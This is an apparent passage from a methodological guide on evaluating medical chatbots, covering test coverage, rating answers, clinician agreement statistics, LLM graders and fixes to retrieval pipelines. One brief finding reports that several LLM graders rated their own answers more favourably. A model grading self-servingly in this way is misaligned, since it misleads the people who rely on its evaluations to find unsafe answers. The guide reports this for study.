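Before SMARThealth GPT, the George Institute built a rule-based tool that gave health workers recommendations based on measurements such as blood pressure. *A Mobile Clinical Decision Support System for High-Risk Pregnant Women* reports that the developers compared the tool's output with a senior clinician's on 200 cases, and then with a separately written program's on 10,000 randomly generated patients. They could test it this thoroughly because its inputs were a fixed list of values. A chatbot accepts any sentence, so its builders have to divide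 the possible questions into groups.

A coverage table lists these groups and the number of test questions in each. The usual dimensions are topic, type of user, urgency, language and input mode. Part of an invented table for a maternal-health chatbot might look like this:

| Topic | Urgency | User | Hindi, voice | Hindi, text | English, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headache in pregnancy | Emergency | Pregnant woman | 6 | 3 | 3 |
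| Headache in pregnancy | Emergency | Health worker | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Fever in a newborn | Emergency | Mother | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Iron tablets | Routine | Pregnant woman | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Injectable contraceptive | Routine | Health worker | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The zeros are useful because they show which combinations the pilot will provide no evidence about. A full table can become too large to fill. Eight topics, three types of user, three levels of urgency, three languages and two input modes make 8 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 432 combinations. A team that can review 200 answers might cover every topic at every level of urgency and rotate the other three factors, spreading the emergencies across all languages and input modes.

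The team can fill each group by drawing at random from the collected questions that belong in it, and ask clinicians to write more where there are too few. If the builders pick by hand, they may favour questions they expect the chatbot to answer. Recording where each question came from also helps the team avoid mistaking a good score on clinicians' tidy sentences for a good score on users' messages.

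Mittal and colleagues publish a table of this kind. In South Africa, for example, 15 of the 37 scenarios concern clinical safety, and a parent or preschool teacher acts them out. The table has no column for language, so readers can't tell how many emergencies the chatbot handled in isiZulu. The study did not combine every scenario with every persona. Its 2,200 South African exchanges are enough for only about one full-length conversation per scenario, version and round.

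### Testing more of the dangerous questions

If a team draws its test questions in the same proportions as real use, few of them will be dangerous. In the Rwandan collection, 1,133 of the 5,609 accepted questions were about malaria and 56 were about epidemic response. A random sample of 524, the number Rutunda and colleagues chose for review, would contain about five on epidemic response.

The remedy is to include more dangerous questions than their share and correct for this afterwards. Suppose a team can review 200 answers and expects 5% of real questions to concern danger signs. A proportional sample would contain ten of them. If the chatbot gets 15% of such questions wrong, there is a 20% chance (0.85¹⁰) that all ten answers will be right and the team will notice nothing. So it tests 80 instead, with these invented results:

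| Type of question | Expected share in use | Tested | Wrong | Error rate | Share × error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 70% | 60 | 3 | 5% | 3.50% |
| Medicines and mild symptoms | 25% | 60 | 6 | 10% | 2.50% |
| Danger signs | 5% | 80 | 12 | 15% | 0.75% |
| All | 100% | 200 | 21 | 10.5% | 6.75% |

The raw error rate of 10.5% overstates the error rate in use, because 40% of the test questions concerned danger signs. Weighting each group of questions by its share in use gives 6.75%. This estimate is a little less precise than one from a proportional sample, because it depends mostly on 60 routine questions instead of 140. Its standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is about 2.2 percentage points instead of 1.8. Getting 80 answers about danger signs is worth this small loss of precision.

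The team should still report the groups separately. If danger signs turned out to make up 10% of questions and routine matters 65%, the overall error rate would rise only to 7.25%, but wrong answers about danger signs would double, from 75 to 150 per 10,000 questions.

Weighting can correct the mix of questions, but it can't make the test questions in each group resemble real ones. The safety checks of Jha and colleagues raised false alarms on 13% of the harmless messages in their test. At that rate, the 781 logged questions should have produced about 100 false alarms, yet the chatbot sent a pre-written template in only 17 cases, most of them justified. Perhaps the experts' harmless cases looked more like emergencies than everyday questions do, or the count of 17 left out alarms from the second check. Either way, applying the test's false-alarm rate to the harmless questions in real use would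 have given a misleading forecast.

### Asking the same question again

A pilot should ask important questions more than once, since the replies can differ. Liu, Jin and colleagues measured this variation in three general chatbots with web search in *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (August 2026). They took 20 medical questions from Cochrane reviews, which systematically summarize clinical studies, and asked the chatbots for the relevant studies. Each question came in three versions, from a patient, a clinician and a researcher. Each chatbot received each version four times, each time in a fresh session, for a total of 720 answers.

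An average answer cited 39.2% of the studies that the Cochrane reviewers had included, while all the answers together cited 74.2%. Part of that gain comes from combining different chatbots, but Claude Sonnet 5 alone went from 37% in an average answer to 53% over all its answers. In pairs of repeated answers from the same chatbot, an average of 56% to 80% of the included studies cited in either answer appeared in both, depending on the chatbot. The user's role also mattered, but less than the choice of chatbot. Answers cited an average of 36% of the included studies for patients, 39% for clinicians and 43% for researchers, even though the requests were otherwise nearly identical.

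In a study by Bean and colleagues, two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. The model sent one to emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. A chatbot with a small knowledge base will probably vary less in its answers, but the consequences can be worse when an answer leaves out a warning.

Repeating a question word for word shows whether the chatbot's answers vary at random. If it gets a question wrong one time in five, a single attempt has a 20% chance of exposing the fault, and four independent attempts have a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴). Rewording the question exposes failures that depend on how people ask it. The headache question could come from the woman or her ASHA, could be typed or spoken, and could be a full account or just "head pain, eyes blurry".

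Asking the chatbot the same question several times takes reviewers' time away from new questions, and the team learns less about the chatbot as a whole from four answers to one question than from answers to four different ones. Repeats are most worthwhile for questions about emergencies. A reviewer can read one answer in full and check the others only for the essential advice, such as going to hospital now. The team should average the results for each repeated question when estimating an error rate, so that repeats don't count as separate questions, but one dangerous answer in four is enough to justify a repair.

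## Rating the answers and measuring agreement between clinicians

After the chatbot answers the test questions, reviewers have to convert their opinions into ratings that the builders can count and act on. Much of the detail in those opinions can be lost in the process. For example, ASHABot's published accuracy of 85% does not show whether any of its worst-rated answers was dangerous.

### What to ask about each answer

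Suppose the chatbot tells the woman with the headache and blurred sight that paracetamol at the usual dose is considered safe in pregnancy, and that she should rest and drink water. A reviewer might fill in a form like this:

| Item | Question for the reviewer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Are the medical statements correct? | Yes |
| Support | Do the retrieved passages support them? | Yes |
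| Completeness | Does the answer contain what she needs to act safely? | No, the danger sign is missing |
| Urgency | Does it send her to the right care soon enough? | No |
| Clarity | Would she understand it? | Yes |
| Severity | How bad is the likely harm if she follows it? | Severe |

The answer passes three of the five yes/no items but could still lead to her death. If the form had only a single "quality" score, each reviewer would decide privately how much the missing warning counts.

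Many forms leave out some of these rows. *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026), a study of psychiatric chatbots, rated answers on accuracy, clarity, completeness, nuance, safety and referral, but not on whether a source supported them. A psychiatrist coded a reply as a referral if it contained words such as "talk to your doctor". By that rule, an answer that tells the woman to mention her headache at the next check-up counts as a referral, so raters in a pilot should also record how soon the answer tells her to go.

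Reviewers can rate severity using the World Health Organization's classes of none, mild, moderate, severe and death, which clinicians applied to harmful advice in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026). The "severe" class includes harm that is permanent or needs a life-saving intervention. Reviewers should rate omissions on the same scale, because a form that covers only wrong statements would miss them. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a safety benchmark built on clinical consultations, models made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and most of these errors were failures to recommend something necessary.

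The wording of each score matters too. *HealMed* (2026), a multilingual medical evaluation, gives full marks for completeness to an answer with all the essential information, even if it lacks other details from the reference answer. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots on a German guideline for mouth cancer and gave a 5, the top score, to answers that covered more than 80% of the relevant aspects. On that scale, an answer that covers nine of ten relevant aspects but omits "go to hospital now" can get a 5.

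### Reference answers, scales and counts

A reviewer can judge an answer directly or compare it with a reference answer. Direct judgement is quicker and allows for good answers that nobody foresaw, but it makes omissions easier to overlook, as ASHABot's completeness scores suggested.

Reference answers take time to write and can be wrong. For the mouth-cancer benchmark, two people independently extracted each reference answer from the guideline, and a senior consultant resolved their disagreements. A small team could save effort by writing full reference answers only for emergencies and listing two or three essential points for other questions. The team should write both before anyone sees the chatbot's answers, because omissions can seem acceptable in a fluent answer.

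Reviewers also need a scale they can use consistently. *Development and Validation of a Large Language Model–Powered Chatbot for Neurosurgery* (Ho, Guan and colleagues, 2025) describes NeuroBot, which informs patients in Hong Kong about procedures on the blood vessels of the brain. In early tests, the experts who rated its answers found a six-point completeness scale ambiguous and scored more consistently with a three-point scale. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rating methods, recommends splitting broad scales into yes/no criteria and cites a study in which this significantly improved agreement.

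Having clinicians rate each sentence instead of the whole answer improves agreement on some criteria and reduces it on others. For *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), six physicians rated 300 answers to patients' questions, sometimes as a whole and sometimes sentence by sentence. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement about correctness rose from 0.74 for whole answers to about 0.90 for sentences, while agreement about relevance fell from 0.71 to about 0.3. Agreement about whether an answer communicated the risks was low either way, at 0.24 for whole answers and 0.27 to 0.43 for sentences, depending on the scoring. This makes sense, since a reviewer can check a dose within one sentence but must read the whole answer to find that a warning is missing.

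Raters took almost eight minutes per answer to rate six sentences, compared with four minutes to rate the answer as a whole. Bologna and colleagues found that rating three sampled sentences gave nearly the same results as rating six. Using three sentences to save time is reasonable when comparing two chatbots, but it is poorly suited to a safety pilot because the sample may miss a sentence that gives ten times the correct dose.

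Builders should publish counts as well as averages, whatever the scale. NeuroBot's average accuracy was 5.28 out of 6 both before and after the team corrected its knowledge base, so the average alone would have suggested that the corrections achieved nothing. But the standard deviation fell from 1.48 to 1.02, which suggests fewer very bad answers. After the corrections, 64 of 918 scored responses still had an accuracy of 3 or less, including five with the lowest score. Someone would have to read those answers and judge their severity before deciding on release.

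### Choosing and training reviewers

Reviewers need to know the medicine, the local rules and the intended users, and few people know all three. A rating form can allow for this by including the option "I can't judge this". Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, gave ten physicians that option, and the physicians used it more often on questions they found difficult. Without that option, reviewers who don't know enough to judge an answer have to guess, and their guesses can't be distinguished from informed ratings.

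Qualified clinicians can still rate answers carelessly. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), one of three physicians labelled 87.8% of answers unsafe in one set after labelling 5.8% unsafe in another. The physician had given almost identical reasons for 79 of 90 answers and had not noticed that some answers broke off midway. The researchers excluded these ratings, having spotted the problem because they had asked for written reasons and had two other physicians' ratings of the same answers. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), the researchers included 15 control items in each reviewer's set and removed one of the six reviewers as an outlier. Builders should set rules for excluding reviewers in advance, or they may be tempted to exclude whoever is most critical.

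Raters usually train by rating a few answers and discussing their differences. The reviewers of the mouth-cancer benchmark did this with ten answers. Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, show what such a calibration round can uncover. They built a guardrail, a program that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies before the user sees them, from four rules that two trainee clinical psychologists had settled. One rule says that in a crisis the reply must include an emergency number. The two clinicians independently marked how severe each user's message was and which rules applied, first for 19 messages and then for 75.

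In the first 19 messages, the two clinicians agreed least on the crisis rule, differing on four. All four differences came from two questions about what the rule meant, including whether self-injury without suicidal intent counts as self-harm. Both clinicians were applying the rule sensibly as they understood it, so more careful reading would not have resolved the differences. One clinician later answered the two questions in writing, and the team changed the rule to match.

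The first round of 19 messages revealed an unclear rule but was too small to measure agreement. The clinicians agreed perfectly on the rule against giving doses, but it applied to only one of those messages. Agreement on the crisis rule rose from 79% in the first round to 87% in the next 75 messages, while agreement on when to refer someone to a professional fell from 89% to 79%. Either change could be due to chance. The percentages for the later messages come from subtracting the first round from the published totals.

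### Insiders, outsiders and blinding

NeuroBot's internal reviewers, six nurses and two medical students, gave it 5.28 out of 6 for accuracy, while ten other nurses and neurosurgeons gave it 5.70. Ho and colleagues conclude that their own team had been highly stringent. These results appear to conflict with one reason for preferring outside reviewers, which is that people who built a chatbot may rate it too generously.

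The comparison can't support that conclusion, because both the reviewers and the answers differed. The ten newcomers rated 50 selected answers from an updated chatbot. The team had been adding corrected answers to the knowledge base for questions the chatbot got wrong, and 26 of the 50 replaced earlier answers that had scored below 3. Of those 26, 24 scored higher than the answers they replaced. This suggests that the corrections worked for the questions they targeted, but it is little evidence of which group was stricter. The newcomers also came from the same hospital department where the project began. To compare the two groups, the team could have mixed some of the old answers, unmarked, into the new reviewers' set.

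Leaving answers unmarked is a form of blinding, which means hiding information that could sway the reviewer. In a pilot of one chatbot, the version is the main thing to hide, since reviewers who know an answer comes from the corrected system may expect it to be better. *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility*, a comparison of five models on bone stress injuries, removed typical opening and closing phrases and reference lists before experts saw the answers.

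Researchers rarely check whether such measures work, but Vollmer and colleagues did. Their three surgeons rated answers labelled with code letters, but citations could still give away the source because the chatbot with access to the guideline cited sources in 89% of its answers and the others in at most 25%. The team therefore used a program to delete the citations, had the surgeons rate answers again, and asked them to guess which answers had drawn on the guideline. They were right 98.5% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The surgeons may have recognised the answers based on the guideline because they were better, and editing could not hide that difference.

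Scores also drifted between the rounds, even though the surgeons agreed closely with one another in both. The chatbot with the guideline rose from 3.80 to 4.78 out of 5 for accuracy, although the main change to its answers was the removal of citations. Builders who compare scores from before and after a correction should therefore have both versions rated in one mixed batch.

The surgeons also agreed less about clarity than the reported figure suggests. The team reported an intraclass correlation, which approaches 1 when differences between answers far outweigh differences between reviewers. It was 0.959 for accuracy and 0.737 for clarity, but these figures describe the average of three reviewers. Under the standard Spearman–Brown conversion, the figures for a single reviewer would be about 0.89 for accuracy and only 0.48 for clarity. These lower figures are the relevant ones for a pilot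 in which one person reads each answer.

### Double rating and adjudication

Two reviewers rating the same answer should work independently, since a junior nurse who has heard the consultant's opinion is unlikely to contradict it. Double rating doubles the work, so Philipp and colleagues limited it. All ten physicians rated 200 question sets, which was enough to measure agreement. Two physicians rated each of another 3,600 sets, and the tenth physician joined in if they left the verdict on any answer unsettled.

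Someone then has to adjudicate by choosing the final label. A majority vote is simple but can overrule the one doctor who noticed a dangerous interaction. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* used the more severe of two labels, which is cautious but inflates the error rate. In the guardrail study, the two clinicians had agreed to defer to the more experienced one. They differed on some point in 53 of 94 messages and settled 52 of those this way, so more than half of the final labels partly reflect one person's view.

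Lyu and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with the other clinician's labels. None of their conclusions reversed, but an LLM grader now missed 1 of 18 violations of the crisis rule instead of 2 of 13. The change in the total is more informative than the change in the number missed, because it means the two clinicians differed on how many replies broke the rule.

For a pilot, I would put any answer that either doctor considers dangerous on the list for repair. I would publish the error rate as a range, from the share of answers that both doctors reject to the share that at least one rejects.

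### Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1

Suppose two doctors independently judge 100 answers:

| | Doctor B accepts | Doctor B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor A accepts** | 75 | 10 |
| **Doctor A rejects** | 10 | 5 |

They agree on 80 answers. But two doctors who accepted most answers without reading them would also agree often, so statisticians subtract the agreement expected by chance. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 both have the form

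(*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, here 0.80, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The two measures differ only in how they calculate *p*ₑ.

For kappa, one imagines that each doctor hands out verdicts at random but keeps their own rate of acceptance. Both accept 85% and reject 15%, so

*p*ₑ = 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745

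kappa = (0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.22.

For AC1, Gwet assumed that reviewers guess only on some difficult cases. With two categories, chance agreement is twice the average acceptance rate times the average rejection rate:

*p*ₑ = 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.255

AC1 = (0.80 − 0.255) / (1 − 0.255) = 0.73.

Kappa and AC1 differ here because most of the answers are acceptable. Kappa discounts nearly all the agreement on good answers as expected by chance, while AC1 counts most of it. If the doctors had jointly accepted 40 answers and jointly rejected 40, with the same 20 disagreements, both measures would be 0.60. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* warns that kappa can mislead when one verdict makes up more than about 60% of the total, as it will for almost any chatbot fit for a pilot.

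For safety, the counts in the table are more useful than either AC1 or kappa. Each doctor rejected 15 answers, and the other doctor accepted ten of those 15. The doctors agreed well about which answers were good but poorly about which were bad, and the purpose of a pilot is to find the bad ones. The low kappa reflects this disagreement, which a reader who saw only the high AC1 would miss.

Builders should therefore publish the whole table, and can include both measures. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* adds that the usual labels for kappa, such as "moderate" or "substantial", do not apply to AC1. Each measure also needs a margin of error. With 100 answers, the 95% confidence interval for this kappa runs from about −0.03 to 0.46, so the data are compatible with anything from no agreement beyond chance to moderate agreement.

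### Why physicians disagree

The largest body of evidence on such disagreements comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with criteria written by physicians. Physicians also judged whether particular answers met particular criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 yes/no judgements, which 186 physicians made on 29,511 cases. Each case paired one answer with one criterion, and usually two physicians judged it.

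They disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of all verdicts were favourable, the formulas above give a kappa of roughly 0.36 and an AC1 of roughly 0.65, a pattern similar to that in the invented table. Disagreement was somewhat more common on emergency referrals, at 25.8%.

Differences in how strict physicians were in general accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in their verdicts. The criterion accounted for 15.8%, since some criteria are harder to meet than others. Neither factor explained the remaining 81.8%. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual voting patterns, the rate of disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

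Some of the 81.8% of the variance that the two researchers interpret as noise in the physicians' judgement must come from the answers. Physicians may agree that one answer meets a criterion and another does not. The two sources can be roughly separated using the rate of disputes. If two physicians differ on about 22% of cases, the variance between verdicts on the same case is half of that, 0.11, out of a total of 0.18. Disagreement over the same case therefore accounts for about 60% of the variance, and differences between answers that the criterion does not explain account for a little over 20%.

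The 2.4% also matters more for a small pilot, because it corresponds to a standard deviation of 6.6 percentage points in how often physicians accept answers. These differences average out in a panel of 186. With only one reviewer, the same chatbot could easily have 77% or 84% of its answers accepted depending on who reviewed them, and rating more answers would not remove the difference.

A second or third reviewer helps balance out differences in strictness and settle the verdict on a particular answer. For estimating the overall error rate, however, rating new answers is a better use of the same doctors' time. With HealthBench's variances, 200 ratings spread over 200 answers give a standard error of about 3.0 percentage points, compared with 3.5 if two doctors each rate the same 100. A sensible compromise is to have two doctors rate every answer about an emergency and a random sample of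 the rest, and to bring in a third when the two disagree about serious harm.

Better questions can also reduce disagreement. A separate group of physicians had labelled part of the collection by type of uncertainty:

| Type of uncertainty in the conversation | Cases in dispute |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

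Missing context or ambiguous wording raised the odds of a dispute 2.55-fold, while genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. Physicians can apparently agree that an answer should admit uncertainty, but disagree when they have to assume missing details about the patient, such as whether she is 10 or 36 weeks pregnant. Still, the labels for these kinds of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disputes, so clarifying the questions will not remove most of them.

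A pilot also needs some incomplete questions like the ones real users ask. The team can leave these vague and instead tell reviewers what a good answer must do, for example either ask how far along the pregnancy is or give advice that is safe at any stage.

### What LLM graders can take over

Doctors cannot reread 300 answers overnight each time a team changes the chatbot's instructions, but an LLM grader can score them within an hour. LLM graders are most reliable when the questions are short and have reference answers. Philipp and colleagues tested nine LLM graders on German medical flashcards. The best reached a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' consensus, against 0.709 for a physician compared with colleagues. But seven of the nine almost never marked an answer as impossible to judge. Five of the graders had also written answers, and four of those five rated their own more favourably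 than graders from other model families did.

On other tasks the results are less predictable. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), none of eight models agreed with physicians as well as physicians agreed with each other on all five clinical tasks. LLM graders can also be too lenient or too strict. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted part of users' messages and asked whether the chatbots' replies allowed for the missing information. Two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70% of the replies, while four LLM graders approved between 66% and 84%. But in *PatientAgentBench* (2026), the grader scored safety almost a full point lower than clinicians did. Because the direction of the bias varies, a team can't apply a general correction and has to measure its own grader's bias on its own rating form. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends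 measuring each criterion separately, since a grader that recognises factual errors may be poor at judging safety.

Models are particularly weak at judging completeness. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared three models with clinicians on whether answers to patients omitted something important. Given a complete and an incomplete answer picked at random, the models ranked them correctly 49% to 66% of the time, where chance is 50%. Even with the models' help, clinicians would have had to read at least 90% of all answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones. When a model and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons matched fully in only 24.6% of cases. The models were Llama 3.3, a medical model of similar size and GPT-5 Mini. The strongest current models may do better, but a team should not assume so.

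A grader that flags too many answers as unsafe can still reduce the number that doctors need to read. The main grader in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* rated 44% of 120 answers unsafe, while the physicians' majority rating was unsafe for eight answers (6.7%). The grader flagged all eight, so doctors could have read about 53 answers instead of 120. But with only eight unsafe answers, a grader that detects 70% of unsafe answers would still flag all of them about 6% of the time. Doctors should therefore also read a random sample of the answers that the grader passes.

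Narrow questions also work better than broad ones. In the guardrail study, a grader based on Llama 3.3 wrongly reported that an emergency number was missing from 55 of 65 replies that contained one. When the researchers asked the same model whether a recognised emergency resource was present, it identified one in 54 of those 55 replies. An ordinary text search works even better for finding a fixed phone number.

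Builders usually justify a grader by its agreement with clinicians, so the evidence for it is only as good as the clinicians' ratings. In the mouth-cancer benchmark, the grader's scores correlated closely with the surgeons' (0.81), but those surgeons could tell which answers had used the guideline. Vollmer and colleagues point out that the grader may share the surgeons' bias. A team that adjusts a grader until it matches its doctors can also train it to accept mistakes that all the doctors miss.

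## Tracing a wrong answer to its cause and correcting it

When a doctor rejects the chatbot's advice that a woman with a headache and blurred vision should take paracetamol and rest, the builders still have to find out what to change. Adding a page on danger signs helps only if the knowledge base lacks one. If the page is already there, the search may not have retrieved it, or the model may not have used it.

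### Five checks on a rejected answer

To find the cause, the team needs a record of what happened between the question and the answer, including the transcript, the translation, the retrieved passages and the instructions to the model. Baur, Ansorg and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot*, describe a German chatbot for orthopaedic patients with a debugging screen that displays the retrieved passages and how the software cut the documents. With such a record, a team can make five checks in order:

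1. Read the question as the system received it. If the transcript mentions a headache but not blurred sight, the fault lies in speech recognition.
2. Look for the right passage in the whole knowledge base. Someone who knows the documents should try several wordings, because repeating the chatbot's own search would repeat its mistake.
3. If the passage exists, check whether the search retrieved it and passed it to the model.
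4. If the model received the passage, compare the answer with it sentence by sentence, looking for contradictions, omissions and additions. Compare the translated answer too.
5. Check the passage against a current source outside the knowledge base, even if the answer follows it perfectly.

*AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that automates the second and third checks for a help desk at an American supercomputing centre. The program assesses whether the passages were adequate before it assesses the answer's quality. A model that never received the right passage will usually give a poor answer, and a team that started with the answer would blame the model. The part that assesses the passages has no access to the answer. A human reviewer can do the same by deciding what the question requires before reading the answer.

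In one question set about supercomputer manuals, 76% of the facts missing from the retrieved passages were in the documents. The percentage may be different for medical guidelines, but a team that treats every missing fact as a gap in the documents could easily spend weeks writing pages it already has.

A team can test its diagnosis by giving the model the right passage by hand and asking again. If the warning now appears, the search failed to find the passage; otherwise, the problem is the model or its instructions. Jiang and colleagues tried this with a new page on a topic their documents lacked. The share of required facts that the answers used rose from 7% to 20% with the new page, but was 6% with an unrelated page of the same length. The missing page was therefore a cause, but the answers still lacked most of the facts after it was added.

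The cause of a wrong answer is harder to find when a chatbot searches several times before answering, because a later search can hide or repair an earlier mistake. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) planted faults at known steps of such a system. When they corrupted the second search, an LLM grader identified the faulty step in 49% of 51 failures, and a method based on repairing individual searches did so in 59%.

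The most common cause also differs between systems. In *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, Vach, Gliem and colleagues (2025) tested four language models on 85 questions about two German guidelines, one on stroke and one on narrowed neck arteries. One author reread the 50 wrong answers and attributed 40 to the search, eight to the model's reasoning and two to the wording of the question. Some searches had mixed up two operations on the neck artery, and some tables had become unreadable when the software extracted them. But all four models received the same passages for each question, so one bad search could account for four of the 40 search errors.

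Ren (2026), in *MAM-AI*, studied a chatbot for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar that runs offline on a phone or tablet, and found the bottleneck in the language model rather than in the search, where the German study had found it. A better search program raised the share of relevant passages from 27% to 40% on a set of Kenyan clinical cases, yet the answers contained no more of the required facts because the small language model made poor use of the passages.

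### Fixes and the faults they can introduce

Each cause calls for a different repair, and each repair can break something else.

| Cause | Fix | New fault to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Misheard or mistranslated word | Add the correction to a dictionary | The program "corrects" a word that was right |
| No passage on the topic | Add a document or an approved answer | The new text contradicts an old one or crowds out better passages |
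| Search misses an existing passage | Change the search or add users' wordings | Other questions lose passages they used to get |
| Passage cut in the wrong place | Change the passage size or overlap | Larger passages bring irrelevant text with them |
| Model ignores or goes beyond the passage | Change the instructions | The opposite fault becomes more common |
| Passage is wrong or outdated | Correct or remove it | Copies survive in other documents |

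ASHABot's dictionary replaced "Anna" with "Antara", an injectable contraceptive. This helps most users, but a health worker asking about a patient called Anna might get an answer about the contraceptive.

Search failures often come from a difference in vocabulary. Ren asked the chatbot in Zanzibar how to treat a pregnant woman with "severe nausea", and it found a treatment page and named several drugs. When the question described the same woman as having "hyperemesis gravidarum", the medical term for severe vomiting in pregnancy, the search missed that page, though it was in the knowledge base, and returned a definition and a student exercise. The answer recommended only an unnamed "antiemetic".

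One remedy is to store users' own wordings with the answers. *Designing Around Stigma* (2026) describes a menstrual-health chatbot whose builders ran a one-week pilot with seven participants and 130 messages. They then added rephrased questions to the knowledge base in English and in Roman Urdu (Urdu written in Latin letters).

If the software splits a page into passages between "give this dose" and "unless she has kidney disease", the search may find only the first half. Baur and colleagues used passages of up to 1,000 characters with 200 characters of overlap, so that text near a cut appears in both passages. Ren instead cut documents at their headings and attached the higher-level headings to each passage, so that a paragraph on doses still shows which illness it concerns.

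Changes to the instructions need the most careful retesting because they affect every answer. Ren's chatbot at first told the nurse to see a doctor in 32.7% of 312 Kenyan cases instead of giving first-line advice. New instructions cut this to 3.2% and raised the share of required facts included in the answers from 14% to 28%, but potentially harmful answers also rose, from 12.8% to 15.7%. In a separate test in which the model received ideal passages, answers flagged for unsupported additions rose from 28 to 55 out of 2,989.

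The same instructions were more dangerous with another model of similar size, where the number of answers flagged as dangerous rose from 4 to 11. One of these answers recommended an antibiotic that newborns with jaundice must not receive. LLM graders made these judgements and no clinician had confirmed them, so the exact counts are uncertain. But the result is a good reason to repeat the safety tests when moving instructions to a new model.

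Jiang and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they told their chatbot to ask fewer unnecessary questions. On 288 test questions, replies that asked the user for more information fell from 128 to 101 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 68 to 37 with GPT-5.6. But the chatbot also failed more often to ask when it should have, up from 4 to 9 cases with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 17 to 24 with GPT-5.6. A team that counted only unnecessary questions would have seen only the improvement. A chatbot that no longer asks the pregnant woman about her eyesight could miss the emergency.

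### Precision and recall of retrieved passages

Precision and recall measure how well the search works, separately from the answer. Precision is the share of retrieved passages that are relevant. Recall is the share of all relevant passages in the knowledge base that the search retrieved.

Suppose four passages are relevant to the headache question. One gives the dose of paracetamol, one warns against ibuprofen late in pregnancy, one lists danger signs, and one explains when to go to hospital. The search returns five passages, of which only the two on painkillers are relevant, so its precision is 2/5 (40%) and its recall is 2/4 (50%). If the team lets the search return ten passages and it also finds the one on danger signs, recall rises to 3/4 (75%) but precision falls to 3/10 (30%).

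Measuring precision is easy, because a reviewer only has to read what the search returned. To measure recall, somebody must first find all the relevant passages in the knowledge base, including those the search missed. Neither measure reflects how important each passage is. Two searches can both have a recall of 50%, but one that finds the danger signs and the hospital advice is far safer than one that misses them.

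A third measure, coverage, is the share of the facts needed for a good answer that appear in at least one retrieved passage. Finding the same dose in four leaflets counts no more than finding it in one. A pilot team that has already listed the essential points for each question can calculate coverage with little extra work.

### Experts judge each stage separately

Kim and colleagues used these measures in the most detailed expert study of medical RAG so far. They tested GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B on the same 200 questions, with and without retrieved documents, which gave 800 answers. Each question had a list of essential facts, 1,924 in all. Clinicians wrote the lists for the patients' questions, and GPT-4o selected the facts for the exam-style questions from experts' explanations.

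Eighteen medical experts made 80,482 judgements. Nine medical students compared passages and citations with the lists, and nine residents or clinical fellows judged the answers without knowing which model had written them or whether it had used documents.

| Stage | What the experts judged | Judgements | Agreement (1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Does this passage support this essential fact? | 30,784 | 0.76 |
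| Evidence selection | Does this citation come from this passage? | 26,032 | 0.93 |
| Answer: factuality | Is this statement true? | 15,970 | 0.51 |
| Answer: completeness | Does the answer contain this essential fact? | 7,696 | 0.74 |

The experts agreed least about whether statements were true, which is the judgement that most pilots rely on. Tracing the evidence was more reproducible.

The 16 retrieved passages together covered only 40.7% of the essential facts. The models then left out some of what had been retrieved. GPT-4o cited 48.5% of the relevant passages it received, and Llama cited 27.4%. More than half of the retrieved passages that each model cited were irrelevant. For instance, GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study that used this dose but did not examine its safety. A reviewer who saw only a plausible number and a real citation might well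 have accepted the answer. However, citations are an imperfect measure of which passages a model used, since it can use a passage without citing it.

Kim and colleagues then repaired the two weak stages. They searched with the model's draft answer instead of the question, and they trained a filter on the experts' judgements to remove irrelevant passages. On 1,278 published clinical cases not used in the repairs, all four models tested were 4.0 to 5.3 percentage points more accurate than with ordinary RAG.

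The experts also examined the retrieved passages for 27 of these cases, using Llama. The share of relevant passages among the first eight rose from 41.7% to 53.7%, but the number of cases with no relevant passage went from five to six. In one child's case, the draft answer named the wrong infection, so the search retrieved passages about that infection. The repair had introduced this kind of failure, which was not visible in the improved average.

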